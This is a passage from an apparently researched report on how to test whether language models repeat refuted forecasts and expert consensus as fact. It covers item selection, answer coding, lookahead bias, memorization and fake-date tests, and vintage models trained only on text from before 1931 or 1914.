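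The forecasting tournaments studied by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock are another possible source. Participants gave a probability between 0 and 1 for events that the organisers had defined, which avoids the vagueness common in expert predictions. As Pratt and colleagues point out, a pundit who says a politician "could get elected" can claim to have been right whatever happens. The research is best known for finding people who consistently outperformed their peers, but their forecasts would be a poor guide to the consensus. A tester would need the median forecast of all participants, along with evidence of what the press and other experts believed at the time.

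### Lists of medical reversals

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used 395 claims from a list of medical reversals published with an *eLife* article. Each describes a standard practice that a randomised trial later overturned. The study tested whether models' internal activations reflect the strength of the evidence for a claim, so it didn't measure how often models repeat the old advice.

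The list is a good starting point for testing refuted explanations and advice, but it needs considerable work. Tayebi Arasteh's version records each claim's topic, evidence grade and truth but gives no dates, so a tester would have to look up the trial that overturned each practice. The study also gave nearly all the overturned practices the highest grade for how strong their evidence seemed before the reversal. That is reasonable to assume of standard practices, but it doesn't establish how many doctors agreed with them.

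Finding controls would be even harder. Among the claims with the highest grade, every true one came from a US task force on community health and every false one was a reversal. A model could treat the two groups differently because of their subject or style, without having learned which advice had failed. Better controls would be standard practices that trials of the same kind and period had confirmed. For its trial results, the same study paired each finding with a version that reversed its direction, which gave 6,962 true and 6,962 false claims in the same style. But the false claims were invented, so they can't replace advice that doctors once accepted.

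### Selecting items and controls

Using only well-known refuted forecasts, which are the easiest to collect, would probably make models look better than they are, because famous failures usually have more corrections in the training text. Suppose that 20 of the 80 refuted forecasts in the worked example were famous, and the model asserted only 2 of those but 50 of the other 60. The difference would be 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 using only the famous failures and 0.80 − 0.83 = −0.03 using only the others. The negative value means that the model asserted failed forecasts slightly more often than successful ones.

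Selecting items that a model is known to get wrong would bias the result in the other direction. This could have happened with the TruthfulQA questions that Lin and colleagues filtered using GPT-3. It is better to set a rule before testing any model and keep every forecast that meets it. The rule might be to take all forecasts for the following year from each first-quarter survey if at least 75% of the panel agreed. The tester could then count the later articles about each failure and report results separately for well-known and obscure forecasts.

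Controls should also match the direction of the forecast. If every refuted forecast was that an event would happen, and every control was that one would not, a model that always answered "no" would reject all the refuted forecasts and assert all the controls. It would get a perfect score of 1.00 without any knowledge of the events. If each refuted forecast is instead paired with a control in the same direction, the same model scores zero. This matters because Pratt and colleagues found that the model they tested tended to predict that events wouldn't happen.

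The wording of the items can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined a collection of questions that researchers had generated from news reports after the events. Weak classifiers could answer the yes-or-no questions with more than 80 percent accuracy by exploiting patterns in them. The paper also estimates, while acknowledging that this is subjective, that over 90 percent of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Taking forecasts from documents of the period avoids most of this problem. A tester could also train a simple classifier on the wording alone to check whether it can distinguish refuted forecasts from controls.

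### Outcomes that change

Official statistics don't always settle whether a forecast came true, because major revisions about every five years can change quarterly figures as far back as 1947. Croushore and Stark report that these revisions can greatly affect how accurate forecasts appear. A forecast that growth would exceed 2 percent might be wrong by the first estimate but right by the latest. If a model's output puts growth above 2 percent, the model could be repeating the forecast or reporting the revised figure.

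A simple rule is to keep a forecast only if the first and latest estimates of the outcome agree on whether it came true, and only if it met or missed its threshold by a clear margin. An unemployment rate of 6.1 percent would only weakly refute a forecast of "less than 6", while 8 percent would leave little doubt. The tester should also take outcomes from the original data files, because tables in published reports can contain errors. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page has a correction to the report for the third quarter of 2026, where three tables showed the previous survey's historical data in their columns of actual values. The forecasts and the data files were correct.

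For explanations and advice, the date of refutation could be when a decisive trial was published or official guidelines changed. If experts still disagree, the item doesn't belong in the test.

### Neutral questions

A neutral question would be "What was the average US unemployment rate that year?", with the year filled in. "Why did unemployment stay so low that year?" is a leading question, like those that produced more errors in Jia and colleagues' study, because it assumes that the forecast came true. "What went wrong with the unemployment forecast?" is also leading, because it reveals that the forecast failed.

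*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) contains rules for generating forecasting questions from news articles, some of which would be useful here. Each question must have a verifiable yes-or-no outcome and must not suggest that the writer knew what happened later. The rules also distinguish events that happen "by" a certain month from those that happen "in" it. Even though the date shows that a question is about the past, the wording need not hint that the result was a surprise.

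Some models may tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. The tester can detect this by asking whether unemployment averaged less than 6 percent and, in a separate conversation, whether it averaged 6 percent or more. If a model agrees with both, its answers show only a tendency to agree. It also helps to ask for a short description of the economy in that year, because a model that gives the right figure when asked might still describe a "tight labour market" in longer text. The tester should keep the results for the two formats separate. Neither format should tell the model to answer as of a past date, because that would change the task.

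### Coding the answers

Answers often contain more than one kind of statement. "Economists expected less than 6 percent, but unemployment averaged 8 percent" includes an attribution, but it should be coded as a correct outcome because that is what the model says happened. "Economists expected less than 6 percent, and unemployment duly stayed low" should be coded as an assertion of the consensus. For a control, where the consensus proved right, stating the correct outcome also asserts the consensus, so the answer counts towards the assertion rate. A wrong figure that doesn't match the consensus needs its own code.

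Coding thousands of answers by hand would be slow. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this with a method that can search for subjects on which a model answers without hedging. In the experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed contested subjects, such as the health effects of seed oils, and put questions about them to GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Gemini could ask 600 questions in batches of 20. A program counted an answer as unhedged if it contained nothing from a list of hedging words. The researchers then tested whether more than 33 percent of answers were unhedged, because they assumed a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67 percent of the time on such topics.

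A search across many subjects will find some apparent patterns by chance. To limit this, the method, called DISCO, gives each batch an evidence score that averages no more than 1 if the pattern isn't real, and multiplies the scores from successive batches. It then sets a threshold that depends on how many patterns it tested and how many it accepts. With 10 candidate patterns and a 10 percent limit on the expected share of false findings, the basic version of this rule accepts a single pattern if it scores at least 100, or two patterns if each scores at least 50.

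DISCO reported an average of 12.0 patterns per run in the hedging experiment, and 11.7 of them held up in a new test with 100 questions each. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own behaviour, it gave 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one held up. Asking a model whether it repeats old forecasts would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it. A tester could use a search like DISCO's to find subjects where a model's answers repeat refuted forecasts especially often, but would need a different way to code those answers.

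A list of hedging words can't provide the codes by itself. The following table assumes a list that contains "may" and "probably" but not "expected":

| Answer about a year when unemployment averaged 8 percent | Result from the word list | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment averaged 5.5 percent. | Unhedged | Assertion |
| Unemployment averaged 5.5 percent, though rates may have varied by state. | Hedged | Assertion |
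| Most economists expected less than 6 percent. | Unhedged | Attribution |
| Unemployment was probably below 6 percent. | Hedged | Hedge |
| Unemployment averaged 8 percent. | Unhedged | Correct outcome |

Each of the three unhedged answers needs a different code, and one of the hedged answers is really an assertion. Adding "expected" to the list would only move the attribution into the hedged group.

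Another language model could code the answers, but this judge might repeat the same refuted forecasts as the model being tested. Suppose it marked 13 of the 52 false assertions in the worked example as correct outcomes. The assertion rate for refuted forecasts would fall from 0.65 to 0.49, and the difference would rise from 0.15 to 0.31. The judge's mistakes would make the tested model appear about twice as good at distinguishing true forecasts from false ones.

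Repeating the test with new questions may not reveal errors by the model that judges the answers. Madras and colleagues used the same model for the search and the new test. A new test protects against chance findings, but not against an error that the model makes both times. It is safer to ask the judge only whether the answer states that unemployment was below 6 percent, not whether this is true, and then compare its reply with the recorded outcome. People who don't know which forecasts failed should also code a random sample of the answers, with refuted forecasts and controls mixed together. If the judge disagrees with them more often on the refuted forecasts, its errors are distorting the measured difference between refuted forecasts and controls.

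## How can a test tell repeating a forecast from remembering the outcome?

The test in the previous section asks a model what happened, so remembering the outcome should help it. Many studies instead ask for a forecast as of an earlier date, to see what a model would conclude from the evidence of the time. Suppose someone in 2026 asks a current model to forecast US inflation for 2021, using only what people knew in February 2021. If it answers 7 percent, it may have reasoned well from the supply-chain data, but its training text also contained the answer. Crediting the model with foresight would then be *lookahead bias*. If it answers 2.2 percent, it may have weighed the evidence and agreed with the economists of the time, or it may have learned the real figure and still repeated their forecast.

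Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that a model's answers alone can't show whether it is repeating a forecast or remembering the outcome. Researchers want the forecast the model would have made if its training had stopped at the date it is asked to forecast from, but they only see the fully trained model's forecast. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real mistake or the model's use of what it learned about old forecasts to simulate a suitable answer. A test needs an added assumption to tell these explanations apart.

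Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, assume that some events were unpredictable at the time. They write the outcome as

Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best forecast from the information then available and ε is the surprise. A forecast that uses only that information can't be correlated with the surprise, so they define lookahead bias as a non-zero covariance between the two. If the consensus was the best available forecast, a model that always repeated it would show no such bias. In principle, the definition therefore separates remembering from repeating. But if economists overlooked real warning signs, as Stevanović argues they did in 2021, a good forecaster could also beat the consensus without any knowledge of the future.

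### What models remember

Sarkar and Vafa found clear signs of memory in models that are now several generations old. They gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for the firm's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers. A model also picked the winners of US House elections from candidates' biographies with 70 to 80 percent accuracy, even where the margin was only 0.5 to 2 percent.

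Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recall more directly. They gave GPT-4o the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for the value. GPT-4o is a 2024 OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The table compares the model's average errors for 1990 to September 2023 with those for the following 17 months.

| Statistic | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
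| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

The model also named the right month and year from a day's front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines 90 percent of the time for headlines from before the cutoff and 21 percent of the time for those from after it.

GPT-4o's memory was much weaker for obscure facts. When asked for month-end share prices, its average error was 11 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 25 percent for the smallest fifth, and it gave no usable answer to over a third of the questions about the smallest. Missing knowledge would therefore be a reasonable explanation if GPT-4o repeated a forecast about a minor company as fact, but a poor one if it repeated the 2021 inflation forecast.

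A model's failure to recall a fact is weak evidence that it never learned the fact, because another prompt might bring it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a possible example. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, GPT-4o replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It could have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

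Hiding names and dates only partly solves the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed companies, places, numbers and dates from earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. When given a single anonymized headline about one of the largest companies, the model named the right company only 7.5 percent of the time, barely better than the 7.0 percent from always guessing the company with the most headlines. An old economic forecast would probably be easier to identify than a headline, as the earnings calls were, because a pandemic, near-zero interest rates and a large stimulus together point to one period.

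### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest approach is to instruct the model to use nothing from after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with GDP growth and a pretend cutoff of 2010. The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 percent in 98 percent of quarters both before and after the cutoff. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, the model followed it much more often, declining to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and getting 69 percent of the rest right. But a refusal doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the figure.

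Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, also found that the wording matters. Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to imagine that it was that date. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question. The researchers then asked models about events with a cutoff set 1, 14 or 30 days earlier, and counted how often the answers revealed the outcome:

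| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Ding and colleagues attribute the high one-day figures to the models' poor grasp of small differences in time. The figures may also be high because the formula counts any correct answer as a leak, and many events are easy to predict a day ahead. Gemini's results are harder to explain this way, because its rate hardly fell as the gap grew.

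They also trained two small open models to do better. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of sample answers, pointing out which facts came too late and judging whether each answer was acceptable for its date. The small models learned to write such critiques, then answered new questions directly. This training cut leakage in the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 76.8 to 0.8 percent, while ordinary training on model answers cut it to 35.5 percent. In longer, encyclopedia-style answers, critique training cut leakage only from 21.8 to 14.0 percent.

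A forecaster who didn't know the outcome would still sometimes predict an event correctly the day before, so a near-zero rate of correct predictions looks more like a learned habit of avoiding the true answer than like restored ignorance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that we can't tell the two apart from a model's outputs after this kind of training either. The training could also make a model produce more period errors, since the old consensus is an acceptable answer for the date and the true outcome is not.

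Newer reasoning models can apply dates to a list of known events, so trouble working out what "before 2010" covers may not explain their failures. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put historical events in order, using only events whose year it had already given correctly. It ordered every pair correctly, but only 45 percent of lists of five and none of the lists of 20. GPT-5 made no mistakes in the study's ordering tasks when it had enough room to reason first. Excluding everything a model has absorbed about how a period turned out is a much larger task, because most of that knowledge never appears as a dated item.

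### Changing the date in the prompt

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a model follows an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date, without requiring the researchers to know what the model remembers. They gave models pairs of prompts with the same figures for interest rates, growth and inflation but different dates, for example May 2005 and February 2030. Both prompts instructed the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures provided. Since the figures and the cutoff were the same, a model that followed the instruction should produce the same distribution of forecasts for both dates.

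They collected 100 forecasts for each prompt and compared them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of forecasts at or below x under the real and the fake date. If 80 percent of the real-date forecasts put the interest rate at 1 percent or less, but 30 percent of the fake-date ones do, D is at least 0.5. Shuffling the forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times shows how often chance would produce a gap that large.

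The researchers did this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, three economic variables and three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1). With 80 comparisons, some small p-values will occur by chance, so they multiplied the smallest by 80. The result was at most 0.008 for every model and variable, and all three models failed the test.

The failures show that the models used knowledge they were told not to use, but not necessarily knowledge of the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the explanations for November 2008 and May 2021. With the real date, the models usually took the 2008 figures as the start of a recession and the 2021 figures as a recovery from the pandemic. Both readings relied on knowledge from after the cutoff, which was three years earlier, but forecasters at the time would have read the figures the same way. The explanations rarely referred to anything after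 the forecast date.

A second test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, so the model is allowed to use what people knew at the time. The models failed this test too, and some of their explanations mentioned later events. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009". But a model can also fail this test because it legitimately knows more about 2008 than the prompt contains, which the researchers call *context bias*.

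For refuted forecasts, the consensus is part of that context. The tests don't separate its effect from the outcome's, but a small extension could. Suppose the fake-date forecasts for inflation average 3 percent, the consensus was 2 percent and the outcome was 7 percent. If the real-date forecasts average 2.1 percent, the real date has moved them towards the consensus. If they average 6 percent, it has moved them towards the outcome. An average of 3 percent would be ambiguous, since the two effects could cancel out.

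This still assumes that the date itself has no effect. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, though large differences remained when the researchers matched the months. Passing the test would prove little, because the same leak could affect both forecasts equally.

### Asking for the outcome separately

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test whether a model's forecasts work better where it appears to remember the result. They first ask whether a company's share price rose or fell on a given day, with no other information, and allow the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". The model's probabilities for these words give its *Lookahead Propensity* (LAP):

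LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives an answer, and a value near 0 means it abstains. Kodak's shares soared on 29 July 2020, the day after the camera company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and that date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and classifies it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues then estimate how well this signal predicts the next day's return, in a regression that also adjusts for the company and the date:

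return = b × signal + c × LAP + d × (signal × LAP)

If d is positive, the signal predicts returns better when the model answers that it knows the result. In 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, b was 0.141 and d was 0.162, so a one-step improvement in the signal went with a return 0.14 percent higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 percent higher when LAP was 1. A similar test that used earnings calls to predict companies' investment gave a weaker but still significant result.

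Lookahead Propensity (LAP) fell almost to zero in 2024, just after the model's cutoff, which is good evidence that it reflects training. The interaction d also lost significance, but this is weaker evidence because LAP barely varied in 2024, which made d almost impossible to estimate. The positive d for earlier years could also arise without memory entering the forecast, if heavily reported days have both larger price reactions to news and higher LAP.

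LAP also measures a model's commitment to an answer, not the answer's accuracy. Qian and colleagues found that the same Llama model did no better than chance on dated economic facts from after mid-2021, so some of its answers about share prices after that date may be guesses. A model that confidently repeats a refuted forecast would also have a high LAP. Gao and colleagues also calculate P(up) − P(down), which shows the direction of the answer. A test of old forecasts would need this measure to tell a remembered outcome from a repeated prediction.

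Their separate recall question is close to the neutral question in the previous section. Combining it with a request for a forecast gives a useful check. In the unemployment example, where economists expected less than 6 percent and the outcome was 8 percent, the possible results include:

| Asked what unemployment was | Asked to forecast it as of the earlier date | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
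| 8 percent | 8 percent | Memory, or an unusually good forecast |
| 8 percent | Below 6 percent | Reasoning from period evidence, or an acted-out error |
| Below 6 percent | Below 6 percent | Repetition of the refuted consensus |
| Unknown | Below 6 percent | Agreement with the consensus without a clear memory of the outcome |

Only the third result is good evidence that the model repeats the refuted claim as fact, and that evidence comes from the model's answer to the plain question. A tester who asks only for forecasts as of an earlier date can't distinguish the second, third and fourth results.

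### Copying the crowd

Training text also contains what people predicted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a betting market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, where users had been posting probabilities and reasons since May 2023. A model trained on those pages could match human forecasters by copying their predictions.

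Suppose a crowd gives ten events a 90 percent chance each and seven happen. A model that copies the crowd gets the same Brier score as the crowd, (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. The model matches human performance but also repeats all three of the crowd's confident mistakes. Answering 50 percent every time would also score 0.25.

The *Pitfalls* paper proposes measuring how much a model improves on the crowd, and even showing the model the crowd's past forecasts. This makes sense for measuring forecasting skill, but in a study of refuted consensus, copying is the behaviour being studied, and subtracting the crowd's forecast would remove the evidence of it. A better measure is how close the model's forecasts are to the crowd's, reported separately for questions the crowd got right and questions it got wrong.

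A model and a crowd can reach the same view from the same news, so agreement alone doesn't prove copying. A tester could compare two sets of questions whose outcomes all came after the model's training cutoff. The crowd's forecasts would have been published before the cutoff for one set and only afterwards for the other. If the model, without access to search, agreed more closely with the crowd on the first set, copying would be a plausible reason. The sets would need to be similar in difficulty, because people also tend to agree more on easy questions.

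### What the remedies cost

Using only questions resolved after the model's cutoff rules out memory of the outcome, if the cutoff date is reliable. But it limits the number of usable questions and requires waiting for outcomes. In December 2026, a test of a model with a June 2026 cutoff can draw on about five months of outcomes, minus the margin of a few months that the *Pitfalls* paper advises, and no one-year forecasts made after the cutoff have resolved yet. Choosing older questions because they have already resolved can also reveal answers. For example, someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a 2025 test limited to resolved questions, a model given the test date could rule out "yes", because she would not have reached that age until 2026.

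Many researchers check results from a large set of old questions against a few recent ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this check is usually too weak to detect memory. Suppose memory raises a model's accuracy from 65 to 80 percent on old questions. With 20 new questions, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.65 × 0.35/20) ≈ 0.11, so even a 15-point drop could easily be chance. With 200, the standard error is about 0.03, and the same drop would be convincing.

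New questions also can show only whether a model follows a consensus that is still open, not whether it repeats a refuted forecast. Vintage models have the same limitation but allow much larger samples, since researchers can use decades of known outcomes. However, researchers have to train a new model from scratch for each cutoff, using text with reliable dates. Gao and colleagues mention a recent vintage model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whereas the Llama model they tested has 70 billion, so a vintage model's mistakes may reflect its small size as much as its cutoff date.

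Even correctly dated text can reflect hindsight if someone selected it later. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a financial news corpus that covers only companies that survived. Search engines can have a similar effect. *Pitfalls* reports that search results for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

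Statistical methods work with existing models without retraining them, but the first fake date test needed 48,000 forecasts per model (80 dates, three variables, two prompts and 100 repetitions). Lookahead Propensity needs fewer answers per item, but it requires access to the model's word probabilities and a large sample of outcomes. Neither method corrects a contaminated forecast. Gao and colleagues' test can indicate that memory affects the forecasts, but it doesn't estimate by how much, so researchers can't work out what the model would have predicted without it.

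## What do models say when their training text stops before the outcome?

A vintage model's training text stops before the outcome, so if the model confidently repeats the views of its period, the cause cannot be hindsight or a failure to learn a later correction. Vintage models are therefore the most direct evidence of what period text teaches by itself, but they can only show unwarranted certainty about events that had not yet happened.

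Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove later knowledge from a model trained on modern text. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget that a world war followed. Their alternative is to train a model from scratch on period text.

### Building a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, which was the largest vintage model they knew of when they released it in April 2026. They trained its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American works from 1930 had just come out of copyright.

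All of this text was originally on paper, so software had to transcribe it from scans. In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional transcription software performed only 30 percent as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Transcription systems built on modern AI models were more accurate but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

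Levine and colleagues also had to remove misdated documents and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They built a classifier to detect anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. An earlier version of the language model, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The released version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

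Training on this corpus produced a *base model*, which only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, the developers first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then trained it towards replies that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred. Sonnet's average rating of its replies rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

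Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback makes the chatbot less true to its period. After receiving it, the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. For the study of old forecasts, the main concern is that the feedback may change how confident the chatbot sounds. A modern judge may prefer answers that mention several possibilities, so the hedges in talkie's replies could reflect 2026 preferences rather than 1930 opinion.

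The developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web pages. The twin did better on knowledge tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Comparing their answers can therefore help separate the effect of old training text from the effect of small model size.

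### Surprise at later events

To see how well talkie anticipated the future, Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured how surprising each description was to the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability the model gives to the exact text, and a byte is roughly one letter. If the model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

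It would be easy to read this curve as a record of how talkie's forecasts get worse with distance. But the score combines the probability of the event with the probability of the words used to describe it. If nobody would write the description unless the event had happened, then

−log₂ P(description) = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording, given the event)

An event with a 50 percent chance adds 1 bit to the total, and an event with a 1 percent chance adds 6.6 bits. Spread over 100 letters, the difference is less than 0.06 bits per byte. The published chart's axis runs from 0.8 to 1.8, so even a difference this large between two forecasts would barely show. Vocabulary probably explains much more of the rise. A sentence about a satellite launch or a television broadcast uses words that were rare in 1930 or had a different meaning, however likely the event seemed.

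Wording can dominate this kind of score. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken from 187 texts of the time. One version of the test checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. Some modern models did worse than random guessing at filling in missing passages, because the correct answers were long and written in an old style, and the models found a modern-sounding wrong answer more probable.

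A fairer test of a forecast would compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "In 1940 the great powers of Europe were at war" and "In 1940 the great powers of Europe were at peace". Most of the effect of the wording would cancel out, and the remaining difference would show which outcome the model predicted. The test would need many such pairs, since "at war" and "at peace" are not equally common phrases.

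The rise in surprise shows that the cutoff worked, at least roughly. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, repeated the measurement with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. In the vintage models they tested, surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff, but it stayed fairly flat in Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. So the rise is unlikely to be just because descriptions of recent events are harder to predict. However, their score included the year of each event, and a number like 1964 seldom appears as a date in text from before 1913.

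The leaked text could also have affected talkie's curve. If documents about Roosevelt and the war got into the corpus, they would have lowered the model's surprise at events of the 1930s and 1940s, which might be one reason the sharpest rise came later.

### Answers about war and about 2026

Recorded answers are more direct evidence of this behaviour, but there are few of them. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's reply when asked whether a second world war was coming. The answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and the nations had had enough of war. But the reply also mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named two pairs of countries that might fight: Japan and China, and Yugoslavia and Italy. It added that a spark "may be applied at any moment" and start a wider fire.

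A tester who coded only the first part would record a confident and badly wrong forecast. The whole answer is closer to a hedge, with peace as the more likely outcome. It can't be scored more precisely, because "may be applied at any moment" could mean a 5 percent or a 40 percent chance.

The answer also doesn't show that talkie repeated a period consensus. Nobody has checked what share of the experts and newspapers of 1930 expected lasting peace, so the answer could reflect the majority view or one familiar way of writing about the war. The warnings don't prove foresight either. Japan did invade Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941, but the corpus contained leaked text about that period.

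When asked about the world of 2026, the model sounded much more certain, and the passages The Decoder reports contain no hedges. It predicted that Europe would have a billion inhabitants, that iron railroads would cross the continent, and that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. It also wrote, "Winter will be passed in Paris, and the summer in London."

This can't have been the consensus of 1930, because the model predicted a slower Atlantic crossing for 2026 than the five days or so that ocean liners already took. It reads more like a forecast from the mid-nineteenth century.

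Both replies are single samples, and another attempt could easily differ. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that talkie "falters or makes guesses" when asked about television or the Second World War, but responds fluently about early aviation. In this sample, talkie predicted steamships for 2026, although it had evidently been trained on enough text about aviation to predict air travel.

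### The year a vintage model represents

An experiment by the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, helps explain the steamships. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he reports asking 100 instances of the model what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. One reply to a question about the current president named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and another named Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him.

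A cutoff sets only the latest possible date of the training text. Most of the corpus is older, and training doesn't account for dates unless developers mark them. Breen suspects that chat training also makes the model seem older. He finds that the base model's output shows good knowledge of the 1920s, while the chatbot, which was trained to converse using books such as an 1859 etiquette manual, sounds closer to the late Victorian period.

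The talkie chatbot drifts towards the mid-nineteenth century when it isn't given a date, but Underwood and colleagues found a different error when they specified the period. They asked models to answer as, for example, an American encyclopedia published in 1897 might have done, and then estimated the date of the prose. Talkie's answers sounded about 13 years too recent on average. The researchers suggest this is because its training corpus contains more text from later years.

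Their benchmark is also a reason to be careful with talkie's chat answers in general. When the researchers measured the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers, the base model did best overall, with a Brier score of 0.1574 against 0.1627 for its modern twin. The order changed completely when models had to write their own answers. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie's chatbot scored 22.6 out of 100, compared with 96.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On passages written to fit a particular author or publication, the scores were 32.9 and 71.4.

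Underwood and colleagues point out that a model's answers and its probabilities serve different purposes. A modern reasoning model can work out one answer that suits 1897, but its probabilities don't reflect how people wrote then. The probabilities are more promising for studying period consensus. If newspapers of the time predicted peace four times as often as war, a good vintage model's probabilities might show that ratio, but a single chat reply would not. Even the best models tested so far fall short of what Underwood and colleagues consider a firm basis for such research.

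### How much later text gets in

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a vintage model with a cutoff of 1913, just before the First World War. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens. To avoid modern influence in the chat training, they accepted an answer only if its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

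They then tested several vintage models for knowledge from after the cutoff by describing an event and asking what it was and when it took place. They used 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had answered correctly, and the same model judged the replies.

| Model | Before cutoff: year and details correct | Before cutoff: details correct | After cutoff: details correct |
|---|---|---|---|
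| talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chatbot | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, main chatbot | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The last column suggests that little text from after the cutoff got into the training data. For talkie's chatbot, the figure is 0.9 percent, or about nine of 1,025 events. But a model that recalls few events from its own period would also recall few leaked ones, so TypewriterLM's low figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The two rows for talkie show that a test can miss much of what a model learned. Both versions were trained on the same historical corpus, yet the chatbot gave the year and details correctly about twelve times as often as the base model.

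A low average leakage rate can also hide leakage about the most famous events, which people are most likely to ask about. Levine and colleagues found leakage about such events. Anyone testing talkie's predictions for the 1930s and 1940s should therefore check each subject separately instead of relying on an overall rate.

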